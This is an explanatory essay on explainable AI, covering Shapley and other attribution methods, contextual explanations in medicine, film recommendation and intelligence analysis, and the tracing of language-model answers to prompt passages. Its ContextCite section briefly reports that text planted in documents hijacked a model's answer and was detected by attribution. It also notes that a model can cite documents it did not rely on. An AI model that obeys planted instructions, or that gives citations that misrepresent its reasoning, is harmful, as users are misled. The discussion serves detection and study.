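# Explaining AI results through context and internal process: what this adds to feature attribution and how it is tested

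## What does a feature attribution tell an analyst, and what does it leave out?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to show why an AI system produced a given result. Its most familiar product is the feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to one output. For instance, a bank's fraud system may flag a card payment and list "large amount" and "new device" as the top reasons.

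Explanations can go beyond feature attribution in two ways. A contextual explanation adds information from outside the case and its score, such as comparable payments or the source of a figure. A process-level explanation describes intermediate steps of the model's computation. Analysts here are all people who must judge, act on or investigate a model's result, such as fraud reviewers, clinicians, intelligence analysts and auditors of the model itself. Judging the evidence on whether the richer explanations give them anything an attribution doesn't requires a fairly exact idea of what an attribution is.

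### Models, activations and fidelity

A model is a function that takes an input, such as the details of a card payment, and returns an output, such as a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. Instead of writing the rule that connects the two by hand, developers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure sets the weights so that the outputs fit known examples. A neural network has thousands to billions of weights and computes in layers. The first layer turns the input into a list of numbers, the next layer turns that list into another, and the last layer produces the output. The intermediate list that one layer produces for one input is called an activation.

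Language models, the networks behind chatbots, process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes an activation for every token position at every layer and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A "feature" in an attribution is a piece of the input, such as a token for a language model, a pixel for an image classifier or a column of the transaction record for a fraud model. The attribution consists of scores on these features, however many layers lie between the input and the output.

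An explanation can be convincing without being accurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility from fidelity, which it calls faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and fidelity is how accurately it reflects what the model did. Suppose a bank trains a second program on reasons that human reviewers wrote, and uses it to caption the fraud model's alerts. The captions would sound right because they imitate people who know fraud, but they wouldn't be based on the fraud model's computation. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. A reviewer who accepts "large amount, new device" because fraud often looks like that has confirmed only that the explanation is plausible.

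### Three ways to attribute

The most direct way to score a feature is to remove it and see how much the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes many published methods as versions of this idea and finds that they differ in three choices: how to remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the effects of many removals. A model that takes two numbers can't run on one, so the analyst has to replace the removed value with something else, such as zero, an average, or values from other payments. This replacement is called the baseline.

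Another method uses the gradient of the output with respect to a feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes very slightly. The gradient takes little computation, but it only describes how the model behaves very close to the actual input. If a payment of £50,000 scores 0.99 and so does one of £50,001, the gradient for the amount is close to zero, even though the amount may be the whole reason for the alert. Integrated Gradients, a popular refinement, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies this average by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values.

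Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe the recipe as a procedure on orderings. Start from the baseline, put the features in some order, add them one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in output at the moment it enters. Then average each feature's credit over every possible order. For feature j among d features, that comes to:

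φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J with j) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of features that leaves out j. Here v(J) is the model's output when only the features in J are present, and the fraction in front is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in J come before j. With 20 features there are over a million sets, so software usually approximates the sum or exploits the model's structure. SHAP is the best-known family of such tools.

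Much of the appeal of Shapley values is mathematical. They add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, interchangeable features get equal values, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the values for a sum of two models are the sums of the values for each model. No other method has all four properties. But the formula doesn't specify how to calculate v(J). An analyst can fill in the absent features from any past payments, or only from past payments that match this one on the features in J. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field and point out that the two versions agree only when the features are statistically independent. If large payments tend to come from new devices, two correct calculations can give the same payment different Shapley values.

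### One payment, two models

A small example shows what the averaging loses. Two fraud models score a card payment on two features, a large amount and a new device. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not, and the baseline is 0 for both. Model 1 outputs 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Model 2 adds 0.5 for each feature present.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature | 0 | 0 |
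| Output with large amount only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output with new device only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a payment with both features, Model 1's output stays at 0 when the first feature is added and rises to 1 when the second is added. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each gets an attribution of 0.5. In Model 2, each feature adds 0.5 in every order, so the attributions are the same as in Model 1.

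The two models differ in a way that matters to the reviewer. Suppose the cardholder calls to confirm that she bought a new phone last week, and the reviewer disregards the new device. Model 1's score then drops from 1 to 0, leaving no basis for the alert, while Model 2's score drops to 0.5. Because both models give the same pair of attributions, the reviewer can't tell from them which case applies.

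Removing one feature at a time separates these two models, because the output drops by 1 in Model 1 and by 0.5 in the other. The plain gradient also separates them if Model 1 is written as the product of its inputs. Integrated Gradients does not, since it gives each feature 0.5 in both models. However, single removals can miss a feature's contribution. Suppose a third model outputs 1 if either feature is present. When both are present, removing one leaves the output at 1, so both features score zero by removal, while their Shapley values are again 0.5 each.

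Feature attributions don't show how the features combine. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) states that individual Shapley values cannot reveal synergy or redundancy among features. Dhamdhere and colleagues designed their index to fill this gap by scoring pairs as well. For two features, the pair's score is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. The score is 1 for Model 1, 0 for Model 2 and −1 for the either-feature model, so it distinguishes all three. But thirty features make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, which a reviewer with a queue of alerts won't read. Even with these scores, what Dhamdhere and colleagues say of ordinary attributions still applies: "they don't reveal the logic of the network beyond base feature importance".

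### The known limits, and what became of them

Attribution has drawn criticism for a decade or so, and some of the criticism has itself needed correcting.

Analysts can get contradictory explanations of the same case from different attribution methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had encountered such contradictions. One recalled a loan refusal for which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Experiments with six methods on four datasets confirmed that such conflicts are common. In a further online study with 24 data scientists, 86% of responses showed that participants either applied an arbitrary rule, such as sticking with a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

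Sarpong and Commey have since explained much of this conflict. Methods with different baselines, or different notions of absence, compute different quantities, so asking which one is correct is usually an ill-posed question. In the example above, removal gives Model 1's features 1 each and Shapley gives them 0.5 each, and neither calculation contains a mistake. An analyst with no reason to prefer one quantity still can't choose between the methods, and she can't simply pick the one with the best test results. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines common tests that delete or insert the top-scoring features and track the output, and finds that the ranking of methods depends heavily on the baseline the tester chooses.

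Retraining adds another kind of instability. When two features carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either, and chance in training decides which. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that rankings of overall feature importance were unstable under retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets. Interchangeable features are equally likely to rank in either order. They recommend averaging the attributions of 25 or more separately trained models and reporting ties where they occur. The instability matters most to someone who reads an importance ranking as a fact about fraud. A reviewer who wants to know what the deployed model did with one payment is asking only about that model, and the attribution may be perfectly correct for it.

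Researchers draw attributions for image classifiers as heat maps called saliency maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. Maps from plain gradients did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed the same. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost at once. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures, so people had been mistaking the outlines of objects for the classifier's reasons.

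The check is a poor way to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passed when images contained several objects but only one determined the label. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score because the noise is different on every run. They also observed that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the patch is irrelevant whatever the upper layers compute, and a faithful map should still leave it blank. These findings do not refute the principle that an explanation must depend on the model's weights, and Binder and colleagues do not dispute it.

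Newer tools that look inside the network can evidently fail in the same way. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, each ideally standing for one concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the usual quality scores were similar to those for trained models.

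*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on using attribution scores to infer what a model would do if one feature changed somewhat. The result applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. If the class of possible models is about as rich as neural networks, no test on these scores can guarantee better results than random guessing, whose specificity equals one minus its sensitivity.

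In a model with a single feature, the attribution doesn't show whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the score. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's output minus its average output. If a payment of £900 scores 0.8 and the average is 0.2, the attribution is 0.6, whether a payment of £950 would score higher or lower. The proof extends this to many features by changing the model far from the case being explained, which can give the attribution any value.

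A worst case need not be typical, so the team also tested ordinary trained networks. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Simpler local methods did better on some tabular data, but no method beat chance on images. Instead of inferring the model's behavior from the scores, the team recommends testing it directly by changing the feature and rerunning the model as often as the question requires. The theorem rules out a particular inference from the scores. Caraker and colleagues wrongly cite it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

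*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines when that inference is safe. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other cases more than the prediction alone does, even slightly. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. Gradients are uninformative for smooth functions in general but informative when there is a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Counterfactual explanations, which give an altered version of the case that would get the opposite decision, have a similar problem on complex models unless the alteration is certain to be the smallest that flips the decision, which the search methods used in practice don't guarantee. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from using one explanation of one case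 to represent a complicated function. Günther and colleagues suggest also providing other information, such as how stable the model is around the case.

### How people use attributions

Attribution remains in use despite this. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) covers both the research literature and the people who apply it. For the literature, the team had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. In 56% of the papers the authors claimed to have evaluated fidelity, and 11% included a study with users. These figures count what the papers claim and don't measure the quality of the evaluations. They are also approximate, because the team checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

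Their questionnaire went to people with direct experience of explanation methods, and 34 respondents had used the kinds discussed here. Of these, 70.6% had used feature attribution in a recent project, across 16 techniques. Only four people (11.8%) had run a user study to check whether the explanations were correct. Another 23.5% had not checked fidelity or had assumed it. Five of them expected the explanations to be right because they matched expectations, and three did not know whether they were right. The most common check, used by 44.1%, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This mostly tests plausibility. If a fraud model has learned something no expert would endorse, a faithful explanation of it will fail the comparison, while an inaccurate explanation that matches expert opinion will pass.

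About three-quarters of the respondents nevertheless said that the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. The sample is small and drawn heavily from universities (17.6% worked in industry), and people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. The survey is therefore weak evidence about people who work on fraud desks or hospital wards. Only experiments that measure how often people decide correctly, rather than how satisfied they are, can show whether explanations improve decisions.

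### Two additions and two questions

An analyst reviewing a flagged payment may want to know whether the result is right, how the model works, or both. The two questions require different evidence.

For the first question, the attribution in the fraud example helps little, even if its fidelity is perfect. It restates two facts already in the record and attaches a weight to each. Knowing that the cardholder has just replaced her phone, or that most payments like this one turned out to be genuine, would help the reviewer decide. These facts about the world count as context. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe this gap in cases where engineers hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe the job is done, while the decision-maker still wants to know whether the data sources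 are trustworthy and what a feasible intervention would change. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that fidelity may not be required when someone only wants to know whether to rely on an output. The added facts must still be true and relevant, which needs a separate check.

The second question matters more to the auditor who has to decide whether the model should run. She needs to know whether it behaves like Model 1 or Model 2, and she can often find out by querying it, without looking inside. But queries cannot show the steps a network takes from input to output, since two networks can agree on every payment anyone has tried and still compute their answers differently. Process-level explanation describes those steps, and fidelity is essential to it because an account of steps the model never took is false.

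The two questions are related. If an auditor examines the model's internal steps and finds that the "new device" signal comes from a broken data field, the reviewer has a reason to clear the payment. But a faithful description of a model's reasoning can describe a mistake, and a reviewer can judge a payment correctly without knowing how the model scored it.

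## What counts as context, and how does an explanation supply it?

Researchers on explainable AI use "context" to mean three things, often without separating them. In the everyday sense, it means facts and knowledge about the case that the model did not use, such as a fraud reviewer's knowledge that the cardholder has just bought a new phone. It can also mean the situation of the person reading the explanation, such as her job, expertise and available time. In one family of methods, it means the values of the model's other inputs, such as the size of the payment when someone asks how much the new device matters.

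Loose definitions add to the confusion between these meanings. A popular definition counts as context any information that characterises the situation of a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application. This covers both a patient's blood tests and a film-goer's mood, but an analyst should judge them differently. Facts from outside the model must be true and relevant, while wording tailored to a reader must still match what the explanation method found.

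### Facts the model did not use

Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023), in *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, built a complete system around outside facts. Their model uses diagnosis codes, age group and sex to predict whether a patient newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes will develop chronic kidney disease within a year. SHAP scores how much each input contributed to the prediction. One screen of the prototype shows a patient with a 66.35% risk and lists essential hypertension (high blood pressure) among the factors, but a doctor who already knows the patient has high blood pressure learns little from seeing it listed.

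Chari and colleagues adopt the broad definition of context but narrow it in practice to authoritative knowledge that the prediction model has not already considered. They attach it to three things:

- **The patient.** The system connects the medical history and test results to the treatments that guidelines recommend for such patients.
- **The predicted risk.** The system compares the risk with population averages and connects it to decisions about treatment.
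- **The features in the attribution.** The system links each important feature to its medical significance.

What counts as context therefore depends on the model. The dashboard can show a patient's A1C, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, as context because the developers left laboratory values out of the model's inputs. If the model used A1C, that number would belong in the attribution.

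To produce the explanations, a program fills in question templates from the patient's record, such as "What can be done for essential hypertension?" Simple lookups answer the questions about the record itself and about how the risk compares with the population. For the others, an early type of language model from the BERT family finds existing passages among 2,379 sentences from the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guidelines. BERT often returned passages about the wrong kind of thing, so the team added a standard hierarchy of diseases and a tool that tags each medical term as a disease, a drug and so on. These let the system discard mismatched passages and include advice about a broader disease category, on the assumption that it also applies to the narrower one. Another rule compares numbers, so that for a patient with an A1C above 10%, the system returns the guideline's advice to consider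 starting insulin early.

The retrieval was unreliable. The team compared its results with answers they had marked by hand in the guidelines. On 71 questions about diseases, BERT's top-ranked passage was correct about 47% of the time, and the added medical knowledge improved the overall ranking but not that figure. On six questions about drugs, it was correct about 90% of the time. Current language models would probably do much better, but a passage from an excellent source can still answer a different question from the one the doctor asked, so checking whether a source supports an answer is a separate problem.

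Four clinicians then tried the dashboard in separate sessions. Each saw three patients drawn at random from 20 whom an algorithm had picked as representative of the high-risk group, and talked through how they would prepare to treat them. All four saw value in connecting the kidney risk to the patient's other conditions and to the guidelines. One was surprised that coeliac disease is connected to abdominal pain. One question was how a skull fracture could raise the risk of kidney disease. The diabetes guidelines did not cover every factor the model relied on. The clinicians wanted to know which risk factors they could change, whether any proposed medicine was unsafe for this patient, and how kidney function had changed over time. By the team's count, its sources could address six of the twelve needs that came up.

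The sessions are good evidence about what these four clinicians wanted to know. The study had no comparison group without the added context, and nobody measured whether treatment decisions improved. Three authors sorted the comments into themes, so their expectations could have influenced the value they found.

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) had asked a similar question in *What Clinicians Want*, before any system was in place. They interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care staff imagined an alarm warning of cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency staff imagined a high-risk score for a patient who looked well.

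These clinicians did want feature attributions, so that they could compare the model's reasons with their own. They also wanted to know what the model had not taken into account, such as part of the patient's history. An attribution often can't show this. If a condition is missing from the list of top features, the model may have given it little weight or may never have received it. If the model never received it, the doctor has new evidence and should adjust her view of the risk. If the model gave it little weight, adjusting for it may count it twice.

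They also asked for a certainty score with each prediction, and suggested that a system could alert staff only when the score was high, because staff already face too many alarms. They were less keen on seeing similar past patients, a type of explanation many researchers favour. They thought these could help with a diagnosis, but not in intensive care or an emergency department, where there is little time. Similarity is also hard to define, since two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes. Even a correct explanation may be useless, as when it highlights a patient's age but the treatment is the same at every age.

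The ten participants were a convenience sample, most of them already familiar with machine learning, and they were reacting to imagined tools, so their answers are best treated as candidates for testing. Still, the answers fit what Chari's panel later asked for, especially the preference for information that could change what the clinician does next.

### The reader's situation

*ConEX* (Khaled and Ehab, 2024) proposes a scheme in which context includes facts about both the case and the reader. Its static part consists of domain knowledge and information about the system, such as what a five-star rating means. Its dynamic part covers the reader's role, aims, existing beliefs, past interactions with the system, and present circumstances, including mood and the time of day.

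Their framework first uses an ordinary attribution method to explain the model's output. A component called the adaptor then edits that explanation, first to fit domain knowledge and then to fit the reader. When their prototype film recommender suggested *Lethal Weapon 4*, the attribution method gave film noir the highest score of any genre for its part in the choice (0.737), although the film isn't a film noir. In 88.4% of test cases, the top-scoring genre was not one of the recommended film's genres.

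The adaptor kept only the film's own genres and removed crime, which scored −0.382. This left comedy at 0.322, action at 0.312 and drama at 0.062. It then added the share of the user's top-rated films in each genre, 0.41 for comedy and 0.50 for action, which moved action into first place. The user read that the system had recommended the film because it was an action film, like 50% of the films he had rated highly. In another version, a language model wrote a sales pitch for someone who was sad, with a partner and choosing a film in the morning.

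Removing film noir is reasonable, because the attribution method estimates which genres raise this user's predicted ratings across many films, and a film gains nothing from a genre it doesn't have. Khaled and Ehab argue that naming action instead of comedy isn't misleading either, because action did have a positive score. Leaving out the crime score is harder to defend. *Lethal Weapon 4* is a crime film, and a user who reads only the reasons in favour doesn't learn that this counted against it. The attributions were also weak to start with, as the simplified model that produced them recovered only 42.9% of the recommended films.

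A survey of 136 people then compared three versions of the explanation for each of three films. One named a genre of the film, one also drew on the user's tastes, and one was the mood-based pitch. The genre-only version was the least popular on all six aspects of trust. The version that drew on tastes did best on honesty, transparency and overall trustworthiness, while the pitch did best on knowledge of films, reflecting the reader's interests and willingness to use the recommender again. The survey didn't include the unedited attribution, and participants couldn't compare any version with the recommender's computation, so their votes for the most honest explanation measure plausibility rather than fidelity to that computation.

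Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, tailor the wording of an explanation without changing the SHAP values. A developer supplies readable feature names, descriptions, background on the model's purpose, a language, and a reader level of "general" or "expert". Their software sends these to a language model, GPT-4o in their test, with the SHAP values and a chart, and receives an explanation in prose. It also sends fixed instructions, including a reminder that a prediction isn't a diagnosis and a definition of the chart's symbols. They added the definition because explanations in early trials confused the average prediction with the prediction for the patient.

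They tried it on a model that predicts liver disease from laboratory results and demographic data. For one patient, the text correctly stated that the level of GGT, a liver enzyme, had raised the score by 0.20. It then suggested that the level was "possibly due to alcohol use", although the model had no information about the patient's drinking. The sentence combined an attribution, some general medical knowledge and a guess about the patient without marking which was which.

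Seven people rated how well they understood the results on a scale from 1 to 5. The five laypeople gave charts alone an average of 1.55, charts with generic text 2.64, and charts with tailored text 3.28. For the same three versions, the two doctors' averages were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2, and they said they preferred something short. The team did not test whether the readers had understood correctly or would make better decisions, and with only seven people, even the gain in perceived understanding is tentative.

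### The values of the other inputs

In the third usage, the context of a feature is the set of values of the other features in the case at hand. *Explanations of Black-Box Model Predictions by Contextual Importance and Utility* (Anjomshoae, Främling and Najjar, 2020) presents a method that Främling first developed in his doctoral thesis, where he applied it to choosing a waste disposal site in the Rhône-Alpes region of France from over 3,000 candidates judged on 15 criteria. Residents near the chosen site would want to know why it was chosen. Traditional decision methods give each criterion a fixed weight, but in a neural network the importance of one input can depend on the others, much as warm clothes matter more in cold weather.

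The method holds every other input at its actual value, varies one feature, and records the lowest and highest outputs, Cmin and Cmax. With y as the model's output for the actual case, it then calculates two numbers:

Contextual importance = (Cmax − Cmin) / (range of the output)

Contextual utility = (y − Cmin) / (Cmax − Cmin)

Suppose that a risk score ranges from 0 to 1, that varying one feature moves it between 0.2 and 0.7, and that the case scores 0.6. The importance is (0.7 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.5, so this feature alone can move the score across half of its range. The utility is (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the feature's actual value puts the score 80% of the way from the lowest to the highest score that this feature can produce. The word "utility" suits the choice of a site or a car, where a high output is good, but high utility is undesirable for a risk score.

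The method does show how features depend on each other, which Shapley values don't show. Of the two fraud models in the previous section, Model 1 raises an alert only if the amount is large and the device is new, while Model 2 adds 0.5 to the score for each. In Model 1, the importance of the amount is 1 for a payment from a new device, because varying the amount moves the score from 0 to 1, and 0 for a payment from a familiar device. In Model 2, it is 0.5 for both payments.

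This is still a form of input attribution. It scores the features by rerunning the model, adds no facts from outside the record, and doesn't describe any internal step. Like single removals, it gives both features zero when both are present and either would be enough for an alert. The method lets an analyst vary both together, but she has to think of doing so. Anjomshoae and colleagues estimate Cmin and Cmax by trying random values, so the result depends on which values they allow. They criticise another attribution method, LIME, for ignoring correlations between features when it generates test cases, but changing one feature at random while the rest stay fixed can produce equally unrealistic cases.

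### What an analyst has to be able to state

Some analysts work to written standards, which are a firmer guide to the context they need than opinions about a prototype. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies, and its *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as ICD 203, govern the reports their analysts write. The standards grew out of reforms after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes.

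Three of the requirements are directly relevant to AI results. An analyst must describe the quality and credibility of her sources, including their age, possible bias and any chance of deliberate deception. She must explain her uncertainty, using set terms for likelihood ("likely" means 55–80%). In doing so, she must separate the likelihood of an event from her confidence in the evidence for it. She must also distinguish the underlying information from her assumptions and judgments, and explain what would follow if an assumption proved wrong.

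A score with a list of feature weights gives her little of this. A well-calibrated score could help her state a likelihood, but the weights don't show whether a heavily weighted report came from a reliable source, or which inputs were facts and which were somebody's interpretation.

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US government intelligence analyst, describes what a generative AI tool would have to supply. His example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. A tool that summarises this as "evasive" driving has replaced the facts with a characterisation. McMahon wants the tool to give the facts first, with quotations and citations, and then add that such driving may indicate an attempt to shake off surveillance, citing a source for that too. The analyst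 can then check whether the source applies. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion.

These standards set out what analysts are accountable for, but following them doesn't guarantee a correct judgment. Critics find them too broad and commonsensical to be informative. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) describes two controlled experiments on how consistently people could use the standards to grade reports. Agreement between graders was at least fair, and basic training improved both that agreement and the match between their grades and expert judgments. The experiments did not test whether reports with better grades reach more accurate conclusions.

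Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Perspective*, surveyed people who investigate alerts about possible attacks on computer systems. Many alerts arrive without enough context, so staff search logs by hand to find out whether an alert matters. They prioritise alerts partly by how important the affected system is and whether the alert matches earlier attacks. The explanations they valued most included confidence scores and links to known attackers or past incidents, and they also wanted to see which features had contributed to an alert. When they assessed two mock-up dashboards, they preferred alerts that came with attack history and affected systems, and they preferred specific response steps to generic advice.

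The survey gives only a rough picture of demand. It drew 236 responses, and the researchers removed those they identified as AI-generated. They don't report how many remained or what share of respondents wanted each feature. Many respondents had little or no experience with tools such as SHAP, so the results can't show that staff had tried attributions and found them inadequate.

### Explaining the case instead of the model

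Added context can be accurate and relevant without explaining anything about the model. The guideline passage on hypertension in Chari's dashboard would be the same if the kidney model had given hypertension twice the weight, or weighted it for a bad reason. Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights to see whether its saliency maps changed. Most contextual explanations would fail such a test by design, because they describe medicine, films or past attacks rather than the model.

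A reader may take good context as support for a bad prediction. The clinician's question about the skull fracture was useful because the feature might have reflected a quirk in the records. If the system had found a convincing passage connecting injuries to kidney disease, the clinician might never have asked. Khaled and Ehab describe a system that explains that a nine-year-old will develop diabetes because of age, and they call this explanation out of context. But if the model did rely on age, rewriting the explanation to fit medical knowledge would hide the error that an auditor needs to find. Their framework partly protects against this, because the adaptor can discard a prediction whose explanation conflicts with domain knowledge, and the prototype keeps the original attributions for developers.

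Khaled and Ehab reply that leaving out irrelevant details or adding outside information shouldn't count as misleading, because many readers don't need a full account of how the system reached its result. This is often right for someone deciding about a case. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know the appropriate blood-pressure target more than how a network weighted the diagnosis.

The reply is weaker when the decision depends on how far to trust the score, and it fails when the model is under investigation. McMahon focuses on analysts who judge cases, but still expects them to understand and explain how a tool produced its results. An explanation can serve both purposes if it distinguishes between its kinds of claim, as ICD 203 requires analysts to do. "The model gave hypertension a large weight" is a claim about the model, and a fidelity test can check it. "The guidelines recommend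 an individual blood-pressure target" is a claim about medicine, and the doctor can look it up. "Hypertension is damaging this patient's kidneys" is a judgment about the patient, and neither of the other two establishes it.

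## Which documents and training examples shaped the answer?

A language model's answer can draw on text in the prompt and on what the model retained from its training data. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a document collection before answering and add the passages they find to the prompt. An analyst who traces an answer to those passages, or to training examples, can open and check them. Chari's kidney dashboard attached guideline passages to a finished prediction. Passages retrieved before the answer, by contrast, may have produced it, so saying that one of them mattered is a claim about the model.

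### From the answer back to the prompt

The usual starting point is ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ContextCite*. It works as follows:

1. Split the documents in the prompt into sources, such as passages or sentences.
2. Keep a random subset of the sources, delete the rest, and record the probability that the model now gives to its original answer, word for word. Repeat this with other subsets, for example 32 times.
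3. Convert each probability p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, while logits have no limits and suit a linear model better.
4. Fit the linear model: logit ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where v is 1 if the subset kept that source and 0 if not. A penalty on large weights sets most of them to exactly zero.
5. Read each weight w as the score of its source.

The penalty lets the method work with few runs because an answer usually depends on a handful of sources. In one example, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences.

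Suppose a fraud investigator asks when a supplier changed its bank account. Passage A is a notice on the supplier's letterhead that gives the date as 3 March. Passage B is an email that mentions a change in early March, and passage C lists opening hours. The model answers "3 March". Three passages have only eight subsets, so she can try them all. In this invented case passage C makes no difference, which leaves four probabilities:

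| Passages kept, with or without C | Probability of "3 March" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| B | 0.18 | −1.52 |
| A | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| A and B | 0.92 | 2.44 |

Keeping A raises the logit by about 3.95 and keeping B raises it by about 1.44, whether or not the other is there. These increases are the weights of A and B before the penalty pulls them slightly towards zero, and C's weight is 0. Keeping A multiplies the odds of the answer by about 52, and keeping B multiplies them by about 4.

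The investigator can now open A and ask who sent it. Fraudsters forge such notices to divert payments, so an answer that depends on an unverified letter is weak, however high its probability. Scores on the single words "3" and "March" would not have led her to ask about the sender. A passage has an author and a date, which an intelligence analyst working under ICD 203 has to assess anyway. Tracing an answer to a passage also helps against planted instructions. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid text in the documents and it hijacked the model's answer, ContextCite ranked that text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

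This is still a feature attribution, with passages as the features, and it has the same limitation as the Shapley values in the two fraud models. Suppose B also gave the exact date, and either passage alone produced a probability of 0.92. Leave-one-out, which removes one passage at a time, would again give both about zero. ContextCite would give each a weight of 2.69, because some of its subsets drop both. But each would also get 2.69 if the model needed both passages to reach 0.92, so the investigator can't tell from the weights whether one passage would have been enough.

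### How well passage scores predict removals

One test is to delete the top-ranked passages and measure how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. Another is to delete random sets of passages and check how well the scores predict which deletions lower it most, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) ran both tests on four methods and three open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. ContextCite's correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 across three datasets, while those of TokenShapley, which scores individual tokens, ranged from 0.11 to 0.56.

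These tests favour methods that resemble them. AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, had slightly lower correlations than ContextCite on Qwen3-8B, but deleting its top choice reduced the log-probability 1.6 to 2 times as much as deleting ContextCite's. AttriBoT is also designed to save computation, since plain leave-one-out needs one run per passage. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists the main ways to do this as reusing earlier computation, scoring groups of passages first, and running a proxy model that needs less computation.

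Lowering an answer's probability does not always change the answer. On cybersecurity questions with six passages each, deleting the passage that ContextCite ranked first removed only 7% of the accuracy that Qwen3-32B had gained from the passages. The other passages could often supply the same information.

The main failure arises when the model has already learned what a passage states. If the prompt includes the sentence "Berlin is the capital of Germany", deleting it hardly changes the answer, so its score is close to zero. To test this in a controlled setting, Trinh and colleagues trained the models further on documents that contained half of the passages. The overlap between a method's rankings before and after this training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. They then tried to use the scores to classify passages as learned or new to the model. The best result was 52% correct,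 compared with 50% for guessing.

Trinh and colleagues call the low scores unfaithful, which seems harsh, since deleting the passage doesn't change the answer. But it is a mistake to read a low score as "irrelevant" and discard the passage, which may be the analyst's only evidence that the answer is right. Classifiers built to tell whether an answer came from memory or from the prompt may do better than reused passage scores. Those in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) assigned 92% of answers to memory when the model already knew the fact and the prompt contained an unrelated passage, although they did worse when that passage contained the words of the answer.

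### Citations that support and citations the model relied on

Many systems instead have the model write its own citations. A reader can check whether a cited document supports the statement, but not whether the model used it. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood were both American and cited exactly the right two documents. In a leave-one-out test on the ten retrieved documents, deleting one of the cited documents had hardly any effect, while deleting any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations.

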